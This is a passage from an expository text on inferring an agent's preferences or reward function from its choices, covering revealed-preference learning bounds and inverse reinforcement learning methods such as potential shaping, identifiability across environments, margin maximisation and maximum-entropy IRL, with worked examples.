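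When utility is only ordinal, the observer can still choose a well-behaved scale. One such scale, which *Recovering Utility* calls the Wald representation, gives a bundle utility t if the agent is indifferent between that bundle and t units of every good. For the agent with utility ln x + ln y, the Wald utility of (4, 4) is 4 and that of (10, 1) is about 3.16. This recovers a function only because the observer chose the units, and the function is still ordinal.

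### When the agent makes random mistakes

If the agent sometimes picks the worse option, every preference in the class may contradict at least one choice. Chambers and colleagues then select the preference that contradicts the fewest choices. The share of contradicted choices is a version of the Kemeny distance, a measure of disagreement between rankings.

They assume that the observer draws the pairs at random from a distribution that covers all the options, and that exact ties have probability zero. The class must again be closed and contain only locally strict preferences. The agent can make mistakes but must pick the better option more than half the time from every pair. The error rate can differ from pair to pair, and the observer need not know it.

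This is enough because the true preference has the lowest expected number of contradictions. Suppose the agent chooses correctly 80% of the time, and a rival preference disagrees with the true one on 10% of pairs. On average, the true preference contradicts 20% of the agent's choices, and the rival contradicts 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 80% = 26%. Over 100 choices, the rival contradicts 6 more than the true preference on average, with a standard deviation of about 3, so it will sometimes contradict fewer by chance. Over 400 choices, the average difference is 24, with a standard deviation of about 6.

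The assumption fails if the agent makes the same mistake most of the time. If an agent usually misjudges one kind of lottery, this estimator will return the utility function of an agent that likes such lotteries.

The number of choices the observer needs depends on two quantities. One is r(η), the smallest gap in expected agreement between a true preference and any rival at least a distance η away. The other is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class of possible preferences, the largest number of pairs that preferences in the class can rank in every possible pattern. A class with a large VC dimension can fit the agent's mistakes as easily as its preferences. If the dimension is finite, the estimate is within η of the truth with probability 1 − δ after a number of choices at most proportional to ln(1/δ)/r(η)².

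For expected utility over d prizes, Chambers and colleagues turn this into an explicit bound. If the agent's chance of being right stays above some fixed level greater than 1/2, the number of choices needed grows at most in proportion to 1/η^(8(d−1)). With three prizes, halving the error multiplies this bound by 65,536. The bound is much too pessimistic, because when two lists of utilities point in slightly different directions, the share of random pairs on which they disagree is proportional to the angle between them. So r(η) shrinks only in proportion to η, and by the general formula halving the error takes at most about four times as many choices.

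Bundles of goods are harder, because the indifference curves can have any shape. *Recovering Utility* bounds the error in the Wald utilities for homothetic preferences and for preferences whose Wald utilities satisfy a common Lipschitz bound. With d goods and a finite VC dimension, the proof shows that the error shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/(4d)), where n is the number of choices. With two goods, halving the guaranteed error therefore takes 256 times as many choices. The printed theorem states a faster rate for the Lipschitz case, but its proof doesn't support that rate.

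### How many purchases are enough

A consistency theorem guarantees success only in the limit, but an observer would like to know how many choices are enough. Computer scientists study this question using probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. Each day, prices and a budget are drawn from a fixed but unknown distribution, and the agent buys its best bundle. After m days, the observer must name a utility function that, with probability at least 1 − δ, predicts a bundle as good as the agent's own choice on all but a share ε of future days. This must hold for every distribution and for every utility function the agent could have within some class.

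Eyal Beigman and Rakesh Vohra first posed the problem this way in 2006. *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference* (Zadimoghaddam and Roth, 2012) reports that Beigman and Vohra proved no number m of observed choices is large enough if the observer assumes only that the agent prefers more to less. *Learning Economic Parameters from Revealed Preferences* (Balcan, Daniely and colleagues, 2014) adds that assuming the utility function is also concave doesn't help.

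This is consistent with the convergence theorems, because they fix the agent and let the number of choices grow, whereas PAC learning requires one number of choices that works for every agent and every distribution. For example, suppose 2,000 bundles on the line x + y = 10 are divided into 1,000 pairs. None of the bundles has more of both goods than another, so an increasing utility function can rank them in any order. After asking about 100 pairs, the observer knows nothing about the agent's choices from the other 900. It will eventually learn them all, but the list of pairs can be made arbitrarily long, so no single number of questions is always enough.

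Finite samples are enough if the observer assumes a limit on how abruptly the agent's valuations can change. Zadimoghaddam and Roth describe Beigman and Vohra's condition as a bound on jumps, while *Learning from Rational Behavior* (2015) describes it as Lipschitz continuity.

Assuming a simple formula for utility reduces the number much further. Zadimoghaddam and Roth start with linear utility, where each unit of good i is worth vᵢ and at most one unit of each good is for sale. The agent buys goods in decreasing order of value per unit of money until its budget runs out. If it buys more wheat than rice when wheat costs 1.2 times as much as rice, wheat is worth at least 1.2 times as much to it. If it buys more rice than wheat when wheat costs twice as much, wheat is worth at most twice as much. Their algorithm keeps a lower and upper bound on this ratio of values for every pair of goods,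 and predicts choices using any values that satisfy all the bounds.

The prediction can be wrong only if a new price ratio falls between the bounds for some pair. With d goods there are about d² such gaps to keep small, and the algorithm needs roughly d²/ε purchases for an error rate of ε. Balcan and colleagues cut this to roughly d/ε by treating each whole purchase as maximising one linear function with d unknown weights. For 10 goods and an error rate of 1%, their method needs about 1,000 purchases instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

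They also prove that d/ε is essentially the best possible. Suppose that each day good 1 and one other good cost 1, everything else costs 10, and the agent has 1 to spend. Its purchase shows whether it values that other good more than good 1 but gives no information about the rest, so the observer has to see each of the d − 1 comparisons separately.

If the agent follows a linear function only most of the time, the observer can still predict almost as well as the best linear function would, but needs to see about d/ε² purchases, which is 100,000 in the example.

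### Letting the observer choose the budgets

An observer who can set the prices learns much faster. Suppose wheat is worth 1.3 times as much as rice to the agent, and the observer knows only that the ratio is between 0 and 4. The observer makes all other goods too expensive and gives the agent a budget so small that it will buy only one of the two. When wheat costs twice as much as rice, the agent buys rice, so the ratio is below 2. The agent then buys wheat at a price ratio of 1, rice at 1.5 and wheat at 1.25. Each choice halves the range of possible ratios, and after ten choices the range is about 0.004 wide. Ten random price ratios between 0 and 4 would leave a range about 0.7 wide on average.

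Balcan and colleagues use this search to recover linear utility exactly, assuming each value is a fraction whose numerator and denominator have at most n binary digits. The table compares the number of purchases needed for four forms of utility, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Form of utility | Random budgets, error rate ε | Budgets chosen by the observer, exact recovery |
|---|---|---|
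| Linear | d/ε | nd |
| Sum of concave functions, one per good, each made of at most κ straight segments | κd/ε, if the segment lengths are known | nκd |
| Constant elasticity of substitution (CES) | d/ε, if ρ is known | 2 |
| Goods useful only in fixed proportions | a constant | 1 |

CES utility has the form (Σ aⱼxⱼ^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ measures how easily one good replaces another. If the agent buys some of two goods and the supply of neither runs out, then a₁/a₂ = (p₁/p₂)(x₁/x₂)^(1−ρ). The running example has just enough data to solve for a₁/a₂ and ρ. The purchase of (4, 4) at prices (1, 1) gives a₁/a₂ = 1. The purchase of (6, 1.5) at prices (1, 4) gives a₁/a₂ = 4^(1−ρ)/4, so ρ must be 0, the limiting case that ranks bundles as ln x + ln y does. An agent with this utility would buy 2.5 units of the second good at prices (1, 2) with 10 to spend. Without the CES assumption, the same two purchases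 only show that the agent would buy more than 1 unit and at most 5.

Nearly all of that precision comes from assuming that the agent's utility is CES. Two equations in two unknowns usually have a solution, so the perfect fit is no evidence for this assumption. The observer would need a third purchase to test the assumption.

Searches that halve an interval also depend on every answer being right, and on the agent having no reason to mislead. An agent may do better by hiding what it values if it expects a seller to use its answers to set future prices.

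### Predicting choices without recovering utility

An observer can meet the PAC standard without learning the agent's utility function. In the wheat and rice example, suppose the observer knows that the agent values wheat between 1.2 and 2 times as much as rice. If wheat in this market always costs either less than 1.2 times as much as rice or more than twice as much, the observer will predict every choice between the two correctly, and further purchases will never narrow the interval. If a subsidy then brings the price ratio to 1.6, the observer won't be able to tell which one the agent will buy.

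Good prediction implies good recovery only if the questions cover every region in which candidate utility functions disagree. This is why Chambers and colleagues require their random pairs to cover all the options. Under their bound, a preference that agrees with the agent's choices almost as often as the true preference does must be close to the true one. The smaller r(η) is, the smaller the difference between these two rates of agreement must be.

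A nearly correct utility function doesn't always predict the agent's choices. If wheat is worth 1.51 times as much as rice to the agent and the observer estimates 1.49, then when wheat costs 1.5 times as much as rice, the agent spends its money on wheat first but the observer predicts rice. The predicted bundle is completely wrong, although the agent would lose very little utility by choosing it. Zadimoghaddam and Roth therefore also study a weaker goal, in which the observer only has to name a bundle that the agent would find almost as good as its own choice.

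## The set of reward functions that explain observed behaviour

An action alone doesn't show whether the agent took it for its immediate reward or for what it made possible later. Even an observer who knows the environment, the discount factor and the agent's action in every state usually finds many reward functions for which the observed policy is optimal. These functions form the feasible reward set.

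### The Ng–Russell inequalities

Let the reward depend only on the agent's state, and let the vector R list the rewards of all S states. For each action a, let Pₐ be the matrix whose row for a state gives the probability of each next state if the agent takes a there. Let P be the matrix for the agent's policy, whose row for each state comes from the Pₐ of the action the policy picks there. The value of a state under the policy is its reward plus the expected value of the next state, discounted by γ, so the vector of values V satisfies V = R + γPV. Solving this gives V = (I − γP)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix.

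If the agent takes action a once and then returns to its policy, it gets the same reward now, but the expected value of its next state is PₐV instead of PV. An optimal policy can't gain from such a deviation, so PV ≥ PₐV in every state. Substituting for V gives the condition in Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*:

(P − Pₐ)(I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

The condition is also sufficient. If no single deviation helps, then V ≥ R + γQV for the matrix Q of any other policy. Applying this inequality repeatedly to the V on the right gives V ≥ R + γQR + γ²Q²R + …, a sum equal to the value of following the other policy forever.

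The observer knows everything in the condition except R, so the restrictions on R are linear. With 100 states and four actions, there are 300 restrictions, one for each action the agent could have taken in each state but didn't.

Suppose an environment has two states and two actions, stay and switch, and let γ = 0.5. The agent switches from state 1 to state 2 and then stays there. If the states' rewards are r₁ and r₂, staying in state 2 forever is worth r₂ + 0.5r₂ + 0.25r₂ + … = 2r₂, and starting from state 1 is worth r₁ + 0.5 × 2r₂ = r₁ + r₂. In both states, the policy leads to state 2 and the other action leads to state 1, so the policy is optimal exactly when 2r₂ ≥ r₁ + r₂, or r₂ ≥ r₁. The reward pairs (0, 1), (−5, 100), (3, 3) and (0, 0) all satisfy this condition.

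An observer who only saw the agent staying in state 2 would reach the same conclusion, because the agent could have moved to state 1 and stayed there. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) give the general rule for finite trajectories. A reward function fits if some optimal policy agrees with the agent's actions in the states it visited.

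Some policies fit only constant reward functions of this kind. If the agent switched in both states, each state would have to be at least as good as the other, so r₁ would equal r₂. Choices that violate GARP similarly fit a constant utility function but no increasing one.

The test no longer works if rewards can depend on actions as well as states, because the agent may enjoy switching itself. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves that every policy is optimal for some reward function, for example one with a penalty of 1 for every action the policy never takes. If the policy always takes the same action in a given state, it is the only optimal policy for that reward function, so requiring a unique optimal policy wouldn't restore the test.

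Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use an explicit formula for all the action-dependent rewards that fit. They study problems with a fixed number of steps. With discounting instead, the formula is

r(s, a) = V(s) − γE[V(s′)] − c(s, a),

where s′ is the next state and E denotes the expected value. The observer can choose any function V of the state, and any numbers c(s, a) that are zero for the actions the agent takes and at least zero for the others. V is then the value function, and c(s, a) is what the agent would lose by taking a once. In the two-state example, the reward function consists of four numbers, and the observer is free to choose two values of V and two of c. The policy therefore doesn't fix any of the four rewards. It only requires that neither loss be negative.

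### Potential shaping

The freedom to choose V makes it risky to read rewards at face value. Let Φ be any function that attaches a number, called a potential, to each state, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ by adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). This change is potential shaping. Over a whole trajectory that starts in s₀, the additions sum to

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + … = −Φ(s₀),

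because each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Every policy's value from s₀ changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. The argument makes no use of the transition probabilities, and in 1999 Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell proved that shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment.

In the two-state example, take rewards r = (0, 1) and potentials (0, 10).

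| Action | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in state 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Switch from 1 to 2 | 0 | 0 + 0.5 × 10 − 0 = 5 |
| Stay in state 2 | 1 | 1 + 0.5 × 10 − 10 = −4 |
| Switch from 2 to 1 | 1 | 1 + 0 − 10 = −9 |

The agent now receives a reward of −4 for each step it stays in state 2, the favoured state, but the same policy is still optimal. Staying there forever is worth −8, while switching to state 1 and then returning to stay is worth −9 + 0.5 × (5 − 0.5 × 8) = −8.5. With the original rewards the two plans were worth 2 and 1.5, so leaving loses the agent 0.5 in both cases. Shaping has changed V in the formula from (1, 2) to (1, −8) and left both losses c at 0.5.

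An observer who found the shaped reward function first might conclude that the agent loves arriving in state 2 but hates being there, and stays only because leaving is worse. The agent's behaviour in this environment can't disprove this.

Shaping accounts for only part of the ambiguity, because it never changes the loss from a wrong action, and rewards that fit the same behaviour can differ in that loss. For example, rewards of (0, 1) and (0, 7) both fit, but the loss from one wrong action is 0.5 under the first and 3.5 under the second.

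### What each kind of data can determine

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) treats a data source as a function that turns a reward function into data. An observer cannot distinguish two reward functions that produce the same data, however much data there is. The paper also treats each use of a reward function, such as computing an optimal policy, as a function that takes the reward function as input. The data suffice for that use exactly when any two reward functions that produce the same data also give the same result.

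In the two-state example, the original and shaped rewards work equally well for imitating the agent but imply opposite answers about whether it enjoys being in state 2.

Skalse and colleagues work out what several kinds of data leave open, assuming unlimited data and a known environment.

| Data | What remains open |
|---|---|
| All the optimal actions in every state | V, and the sizes of the losses c |
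| The action probabilities of an agent that follows the logit choice rule | V, which potential shaping can change |
| Preferences between lotteries over complete trajectories | The scale of the rewards, and shaping that gives every starting state the same potential |
| Error rates in noisy comparisons between pieces of trajectories | Nothing, for transitions that can happen |

Each of the first three kinds of data also leaves open how a reward is divided among an action's possible next states, the rewards of transitions that the agent can't reach, or both.

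The second row follows from the logit choice rule, under which an agent makes a mistake less often the more it loses by it. If the scaling factor is 2 and the agent loses 0.5 by staying in state 1, it takes the better action e^(2 × 0.5) ≈ 2.7 times as often as it stays. An observer who knows the scaling factor can therefore calculate each loss from how often the agent takes each action.

Noisy comparisons can be more informative than perfect ones. A judge who never errs always picks a trajectory worth 2 over one worth 1, and would do the same if the first were worth 200. With logit errors, the share of wrong picks shows how far apart the two values are. However, Skalse and colleagues stress that this result holds only if the errors have exactly the assumed form and the comparisons are repeated often enough to measure how frequent the errors are.

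The assumption in the first row is that the agent takes each optimal action some of the time. Under this assumption, the policy of switching to state 2 and staying there rules out (0, 0), because an agent with no preference between the states would sometimes act differently. Any reward function the observer then picks produces the right policy. Without the assumption, the observer may pick (0, 0), and a machine optimizing that function could do anything.

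Computing an optimal policy for the same environment requires relatively little information about the reward function, and nearly every data source in the analysis provides enough. Noiseless comparisons of trajectories are an exception because they only show how the trajectories rank. If an action can lead to different trajectories by chance, the observer also needs to know how much better one is than another, just as the choice between coffee and a coin toss for cocoa depended on more than the ranking of the drinks.

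### Using the reward function in a changed environment

In an environment with only two states, the observed policy almost fully determines the reward function. Any rewards with r₂ > r₁ can be shifted and rescaled to (0, 1) without changing any decision, so all agents with such rewards would behave identically in every environment built from the same two states.

Suppose a wall has always kept the agent from reaching a third state. The agent's behaviour then places no restriction on that state's reward, r₃. If someone opens a door from state 2 to state 3, an agent that goes through and stays will get 1 + 0.5 × 2r₃ = 1 + r₃, compared with 2 for remaining in state 2. An agent with rewards (0, 1, 5) will go and one with rewards (0, 1, 0) will not, although they behaved identically until the door opened. A learning algorithm that reports a single reward function will still give a number for r₃,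 but that number comes from the algorithm's design, such as a preference for small rewards, and not from the agent's behaviour.

Transfer can fail even when the agent has visited every state. Suppose the earlier bird tries to fly to the field in a storm and half its attempts fail. If a reward of −2 per attempt explains its behaviour, a reward of 508 for each success and −512 for each failure explains it equally well, because the average is the same. If the wind eases and 60% of attempts succeed, the average under the second function rises to 0.6 × 508 − 0.4 × 512 = 100, while under the first it is still −2.

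Skalse and colleagues prove that whenever the transition probabilities change, for any average reward one chooses, some reward function that fitted perfectly in the old environment gives that average in the new one. The theorem assumes that rewards can vary with the next state and have no size limit. If every reward in the bird example had to be between −10 and 10, the new average could only be between −3.6 and −0.4. For small changes in the environment, a plausible limit on the size of rewards therefore removes most of the danger. This limit doesn't help with the third state, where r₃ could still be anything within it.

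### Watching the agent in several environments

The original and shaped rewards in the two-state example imply the same behaviour at γ = 0.5, but not at γ = 0.9. A more patient agent with the original rewards still goes to state 2 and stays. One with the shaped rewards of 0, 5, −4 and −9 would leave state 2, because staying gives a discounted total of −40 and leaving gives −9 once. Observing behaviour at different discount factors can therefore distinguish between reward functions that imply the same policy at one of them.

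Amin and Singh study an observer who can change the environment while the agent's rewards stay the same. They assume that rewards depend only on the state, and they separate two kinds of ambiguity. The first kind remains whatever the experiment, because no experiment can determine the reward function's zero point and scale or exclude a constant reward function. The second kind arises because a single environment didn't offer the agent the choices needed to tell the remaining reward functions apart.

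In one of their examples, an agent in a maze takes the shortest path to a square x, which passes through a square y. The agent may care only about x, or it may like y as well. In another maze, the agent settles at y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4. With a discount factor of 0.8 and no rewards elsewhere, that choice would show that y is worth at least 0.8⁷, or about 21%, as much as x.

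If the observer can create any transitions at all, a few experiments are enough:

1. Divide the states into pairs and let the agent stay where it is or move to the other member of its pair. Its choices show which state in each pair is better. Pair up the winners and repeat until one state remains, then find the worst state in the same way.
2. In every other state, let the agent choose between staying there forever and a gamble that takes it permanently to the best or the worst state. Adjust the odds after each answer to halve the range of possible rewards for that state.

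The second step applies von Neumann and Morgenstern's method of measuring utility to all the states at once. With 100 states, it takes about seven experiments to find the best state and about seven to find the worst. Ten more determine every state's reward to within a thousandth of the difference between the best and worst rewards. Each experiment reveals the agent's whole policy, so the method observes many choices in a small number of environments.

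Because real experimenters have less freedom, Amin and Singh also study an observer who can only move the walls of a maze with 100 squares. In their simulations, one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze and a standard rule for picking one reward function, the largest error for any square was above 5, even with the best of many mazes and settings. Their algorithm chooses each new maze so that even the least informative response rules out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible. It does almost as well as the best possible plan of n mazes while using only a logarithmic factor more mazes.

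Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, allow rewards to depend on actions. Their agents get a bonus for varying their actions, so they follow a form of the logit choice rule. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 40 unknown rewards. The action probabilities in each state must sum to 1, so they supply only 30 independent numbers, and the 10 values of V, one per state, remain free. A second agent with the same rewards but a different discount factor or environment adds 10 more unknown values. Setting the two agents' formulas for the rewards equal gives 40 linear equations in these 20 unknowns. If the discount factors or environments differ enough, the equations determine the rewards up to an added constant.

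Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a test for "differ enough" that the observer can apply in advance. A matrix built from the discount factors and transition probabilities must have rank 2S − 1, one less than the number of unknown values. The two-state environment passes this test for agents that differ only in their discount factors. Passing doesn't guarantee a good estimate. Cao and colleagues point out that small errors in the estimated policies can become large errors in the rewards if the equations are nearly redundant, as they would be for discount factors of 0.5 and 0.51.

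Two agents with identical rewards but different patience may also be hard to find. When there are more equations than unknowns, the observer can at least detect many cases in which the rewards differ, because the equations then have no solution.

A deadline can replace the second agent. On the last step, the agent considers only its present reward and a final payoff. On the step before, it considers one more reward, so the change in its behaviour helps separate present rewards from future ones. Cao and colleagues prove that this can identify rewards that don't change over time, up to a constant, if the observer knows the final payoff. In the two-state environment, a horizon of two steps is enough.

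If no action affects the weather, a bonus for sunny days changes no decision. Rolland and colleagues prove that in such cases the reward function cannot be identified from any number of agents. This does not harm predictions of behaviour as long as nobody can control the weather. The same paper gives conditions under which any reward function that fits two agents leads to an optimal policy in a third environment, even if that reward function differs from the true one.

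### Estimating the set from samples

So far the observer has known the transition probabilities and the agent's policy. Metelli and colleagues ask how many samples an observer needs to estimate the feasible set when both are unknown. In any state, the observer can try any action and see where it leads, and can ask what the agent would do. They measure error by the Hausdorff distance between the true and estimated sets, which is the largest distance from a reward function in either set to the nearest one in the other. If this distance is small, every reward function in the true set has a close match in the estimated set, and vice versa.

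With S states, A actions and H steps, an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ requires a number of samples at least proportional to

H³SA(S + ln(1/δ))/ε².

Trying every action equally often in every state achieves this, up to logarithmic factors. Halving the error takes four times as many samples, and doubling the number of steps takes eight times as many. When there are many states, doubling their number takes about four times as many. The observer needs to know only which actions the agent's policy ever takes, because an optimal agent takes only optimal actions. If the agent always takes the same action in a given state and step, asking once for each state and step is enough.

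The result requires rewards that can depend on the action and the time. Simpler rewards can make the problem much harder, as an example from Metelli and colleagues shows. One action leads to a good or a bad state with equal probability. Another leads to the good state 51% of the time, and the agent chooses it. If rewards depend only on the state, the good state's reward must be at least as high as the bad state's. But an observer who estimates the 51% as 49% will conclude the reverse. The true rewards might be 1 for the good state and −1 for the bad one, and no function in the estimated set comes closer than 0 for both. Telling 51% from 50% with reasonable confidence takes about 10,000 trials, and the number grows without limit as the two probabilities approach each other.

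When rewards can depend on actions, the same mistake has little effect. The observer can keep the values 1 and −1 and explain the choice with a bonus of 0.02 for the second action, so the estimated set still contains a function close to the true one. Metelli and colleagues find the same instability when rewards must stay the same over time, and when the agent's actions must be better than the alternatives by a fixed margin. Each of these assumptions shrinks the feasible set, but the smaller set can change abruptly with the data.

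### Rewards that almost fit

A driver or a helicopter pilot can face far more situations than an observer could sample. In *Reward Compatibility*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) prove that no algorithm can learn the feasible set efficiently in such problems, even if a few known features determine all the rewards and transitions.

The proof uses a one-step problem with, say, a million states and two actions. The first action is worth θ in every state and the second is worth 0. If the agent always takes the first, any θ from 0 to 1 fits. If it takes the second in just one state, only θ = 0 fits, because the agent must be indifferent between the two actions. An observer who has seen only the first action but hasn't checked every state therefore can't tell whether the set of fitting values is the whole interval or just 0.

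The problem arises because each reward function is judged only as fitting the behaviour or not. Lazzati and colleagues instead measure how far the agent's policy falls short of the best possible policy under a given reward function. In their example, an agent eats a muffin when it could have had cake or soup. One reward function gives the muffin 0.99, the cake 1 and the soup 0, and another gives only the cake a positive reward, of 1. Neither belongs to the feasible set, but the agent falls short by 0.01 under the first and by 1 under the second. In the problem with a million equally likely states, a single departure from the first action lowers the agent's average reward by at most a millionth, so the observer no longer has to find it.

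No program could list the infinitely many reward functions in the set, so the algorithm takes one at a time and reports whether the shortfall is below a chosen threshold. The table gives the number of environment samples the algorithm needs, up to constants and logarithmic factors.

| Setting | Samples |
|---|---|
| A list of S states, with exploration | H³SA(S + ln(1/δ))/ε² |
| Rewards and transitions linear in d features, with exploration | H⁵d(d + ln(1/δ))/ε² |
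| A list of S states, with a fixed set of recordings | H⁴ln(1/δ)(S + ln(1/δ))/(ε²m) |

The second bound doesn't depend on the number of states. In the third, m measures how well the recordings cover the environment. If they rarely include some relevant situation, m is small and the observer needs many more recordings.

However, the shortfall depends on the scale of the rewards. Dividing the second set of food rewards by 100 reduces its shortfall from 1 to 0.01, the same as the first set's, though it still gives only the cake a positive reward. A constant reward function has no shortfall. The observer therefore has to fix the range of the rewards before comparing reward functions. Even then, a small shortfall is no evidence that a function is the true one.

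If the observer assumes that rewards are a weighted sum of known features and that the agent follows a form of the logit choice rule, the observer can also estimate the weights directly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the squared error in the weights then falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of recorded trajectories. Halving the typical error therefore takes four times as many trajectories, but the trajectories don't have to cover every state. The error measure largely discounts differences in the weights that barely affect behaviour and ignores those that don't affect it, so the theorem is compatible with the ambiguity described above.

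### Learning from several imperfect agents

The feasible set can also allow for agents that make mistakes, if the observer knows a limit on how much reward those mistakes lose. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) combine evidence from several agents that share a reward function, each with a stated limit on how far its behaviour falls short of optimal. The observer keeps only the reward functions under which every agent stays within its limit. The paper fixes the scale by requiring rewards to be at least zero and to sum to 1 over all states and actions.

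Suppose two eaters choose among a muffin, cake and soup. The first eats the muffin half the time and the cake half the time, and the second alternates between the muffin and the soup. Each is stated to fall short of the best available average reward by at most 0.5, which is correct if only the muffin is worth anything. The observer couldn't exclude a reward of 1 for the cake and 0 for everything else from the first eater's choices alone. The second eater's choices exclude it, because the second eater never eats the cake and would then fall short by 1. The cake's reward can now be at most 2/3.

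Adding an agent never enlarges the set. Kim and colleagues prove that the set must shrink if the new agent spends enough time on combinations of state and action that the others never covered and has a low enough limit. For example, if the earlier agents have covered 20 combinations and the new agent spends 10% of its discounted time on others, a limit below 0.1/20 = 0.005 is sufficient.

They also bound how badly a truly optimal policy could score under any surviving reward function. One bound is small when a mixture of the observed agents behaves almost optimally and their limits are low. Another can be small even if every agent is far from optimal, as long as the agents' mistakes are varied enough to rule out each wrong reward function.

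The set of reward functions that explain the observed behaviour depends on the stated limits. If a limit is too low, it can exclude the true reward function, and if it is too high, the agent's behaviour rules out very few functions. Even with perfect limits, the set still includes a function that rewards every action equally.

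## Methods that select one reward function

An observer who wants to predict an agent in a new environment, or to build a machine that acts for it, usually needs a single reward function. More than one function fits the agent's behaviour, so every method adds its own rule or assumption to choose one.

### The widest margin

The feasible set for an optimal policy is defined by linear inequalities, so a linear program can search it once the observer chooses a quantity to maximise. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell maximise the margin, the gap in value between the agent's action and the next best one, summed over all states. They limit each reward to a fixed range because doubling the rewards would otherwise double the margin. They also subtract a penalty, λ times the sum of the rewards' absolute values, which favours functions with few non-zero rewards.

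Suppose an agent picks a muffin over cake and soup, and each reward must lie between −1 and 1. If λ is below 1/2, the program gives the muffin 1 and the other two −1. If λ is between 1/2 and 1, it gives the muffin 1 and the other two 0. If λ is above 1, the penalty outweighs the margin, so all three get 0. None of these reward functions describes an agent that likes cake almost as much as muffins, although such an agent would have made the same choice.

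The program needs the agent's whole policy and assumes the agent never makes a mistake. Later versions of the margin method accept recorded behaviour with errors, but *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) points out that these versions still work poorly when no reward function makes that behaviour clearly better than the alternatives.

### Matching feature averages

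*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = w·φ(s). For a driver, the features might show whether the car has just hit something and whether it is in the middle lane. A policy's value is then w·μ, where μ lists the average discounted total of each feature under that policy. Two policies with the same μ have the same value for any w, so an observer can perform as well as the agent by matching the agent's μ, without knowing w.

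The algorithm searches for such a policy as follows:

1. Start with any policy and compute its μ.
2. Find the weights, with w of length at most 1, under which the agent beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is below a chosen tolerance, stop. Some mixture of the policies found so far nearly matches the agent's μ.
4. Otherwise, compute the optimal policy for these weights, add it to the collection and go back to step 2.

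In the two-state environment from the previous section, the agent switches from state 1 to state 2 and stays there. With γ = 0.5 and one feature per state, its discounted totals are (1, 1). If the search starts with the policy of always staying put, whose totals are (2, 0), step 2 gives weights of about (−0.71, 0.71). The optimal policy for these weights is the agent's own, so the search ends. If the search had started with the agent's policy, it would have ended immediately without useful weights. Abbeel and Ng acknowledge that their method may never recover the agent's reward function.

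The performance guarantee for feature matching doesn't depend on the number of states. With ten features, a discount factor γ of 0.9 and rewards no larger than 1, the total discounted reward is at most 10. The formula then requires about 12,000 recorded trajectories for the learned policy's total to be within 1 of the agent's with 95% probability. The guarantee applies only in the environment where the observer matched the features, because the same policy can have different feature expectations μ in another environment.

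### The logit choice rule

Under the logit choice rule, an agent picks each option with probability proportional to exp(βU), where U is the option's utility and β is a scaling factor. An agent with a large β rarely errs. The natural logarithm of the odds of choosing one option over another equals β times the difference in their utilities. If the agent chooses coffee over tea 88% of the time, the odds are 0.88/0.12, or about 7.3, so the scaled difference in utility is about 2.

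The observer can't separate the utility difference from β. A difference of 2 with β = 1 (a strong preference in a careless agent) gives the same choice probabilities as a difference of 0.1 with β = 20 (a weak preference in a careful agent). Observing more choices doesn't help, because β multiplies every utility.

However, they do reveal ratios of utility differences. If the agent also chooses cocoa over coffee 73% of the time, that scaled difference is 1, so the utility difference between coffee and cocoa is half that between tea and coffee. As with noisy comparisons of trajectories, this cardinal information depends on the errors following the logit rule.

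Economists derive the same rule from an agent that makes no errors. Each option's utility includes a random shock that only the agent sees, and the agent picks the option with the highest total. If the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, the choice probabilities are exactly logit. An observer therefore can't tell from the choices alone whether the agent is making errors or responding to something the observer can't see.

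### Maximum entropy

Many mixtures of policies can match the same feature averages. Ziebart and colleagues therefore choose the matching probability distribution over paths that has the highest entropy, meaning the most evenly spread one. When each action's outcome is certain, each path's probability is then proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so the logit rule applies to whole paths.

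To fit the weights, the observer compares the feature totals in the recorded paths with those the model predicts. If the recorded paths contain more of a feature than predicted, the observer raises its weight, and if they contain less, the observer lowers it. For example, if a driver takes a 10-minute route over a 12-minute one 88% of the time, the fitted weight on travel time is about −1 per minute.

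Maximum entropy applies the rule to whole paths, while some earlier methods applied it to the value of each action, assuming optimal choices afterward. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first road. Maximum entropy gives each route a probability of one third. The action-based rule gives the separate route 50% and the other two 25% each, because the first choice is between two equally good roads.

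Ziebart and colleagues compared these approaches on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles on a network of more than 300,000 road segments. They described each route by 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of left turns, and tested the fitted models on 7,403 trips. Given the start and destination, the maximum-entropy model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's, compared with 77.3% for the action-based model and 75.3% for a margin method. Predicting the fastest route gave 72.4%. The differences were statistically significant, but the test measures prediction on the same roads. The drivers' true weights are unknown, so the fitted weights can't be checked against them.

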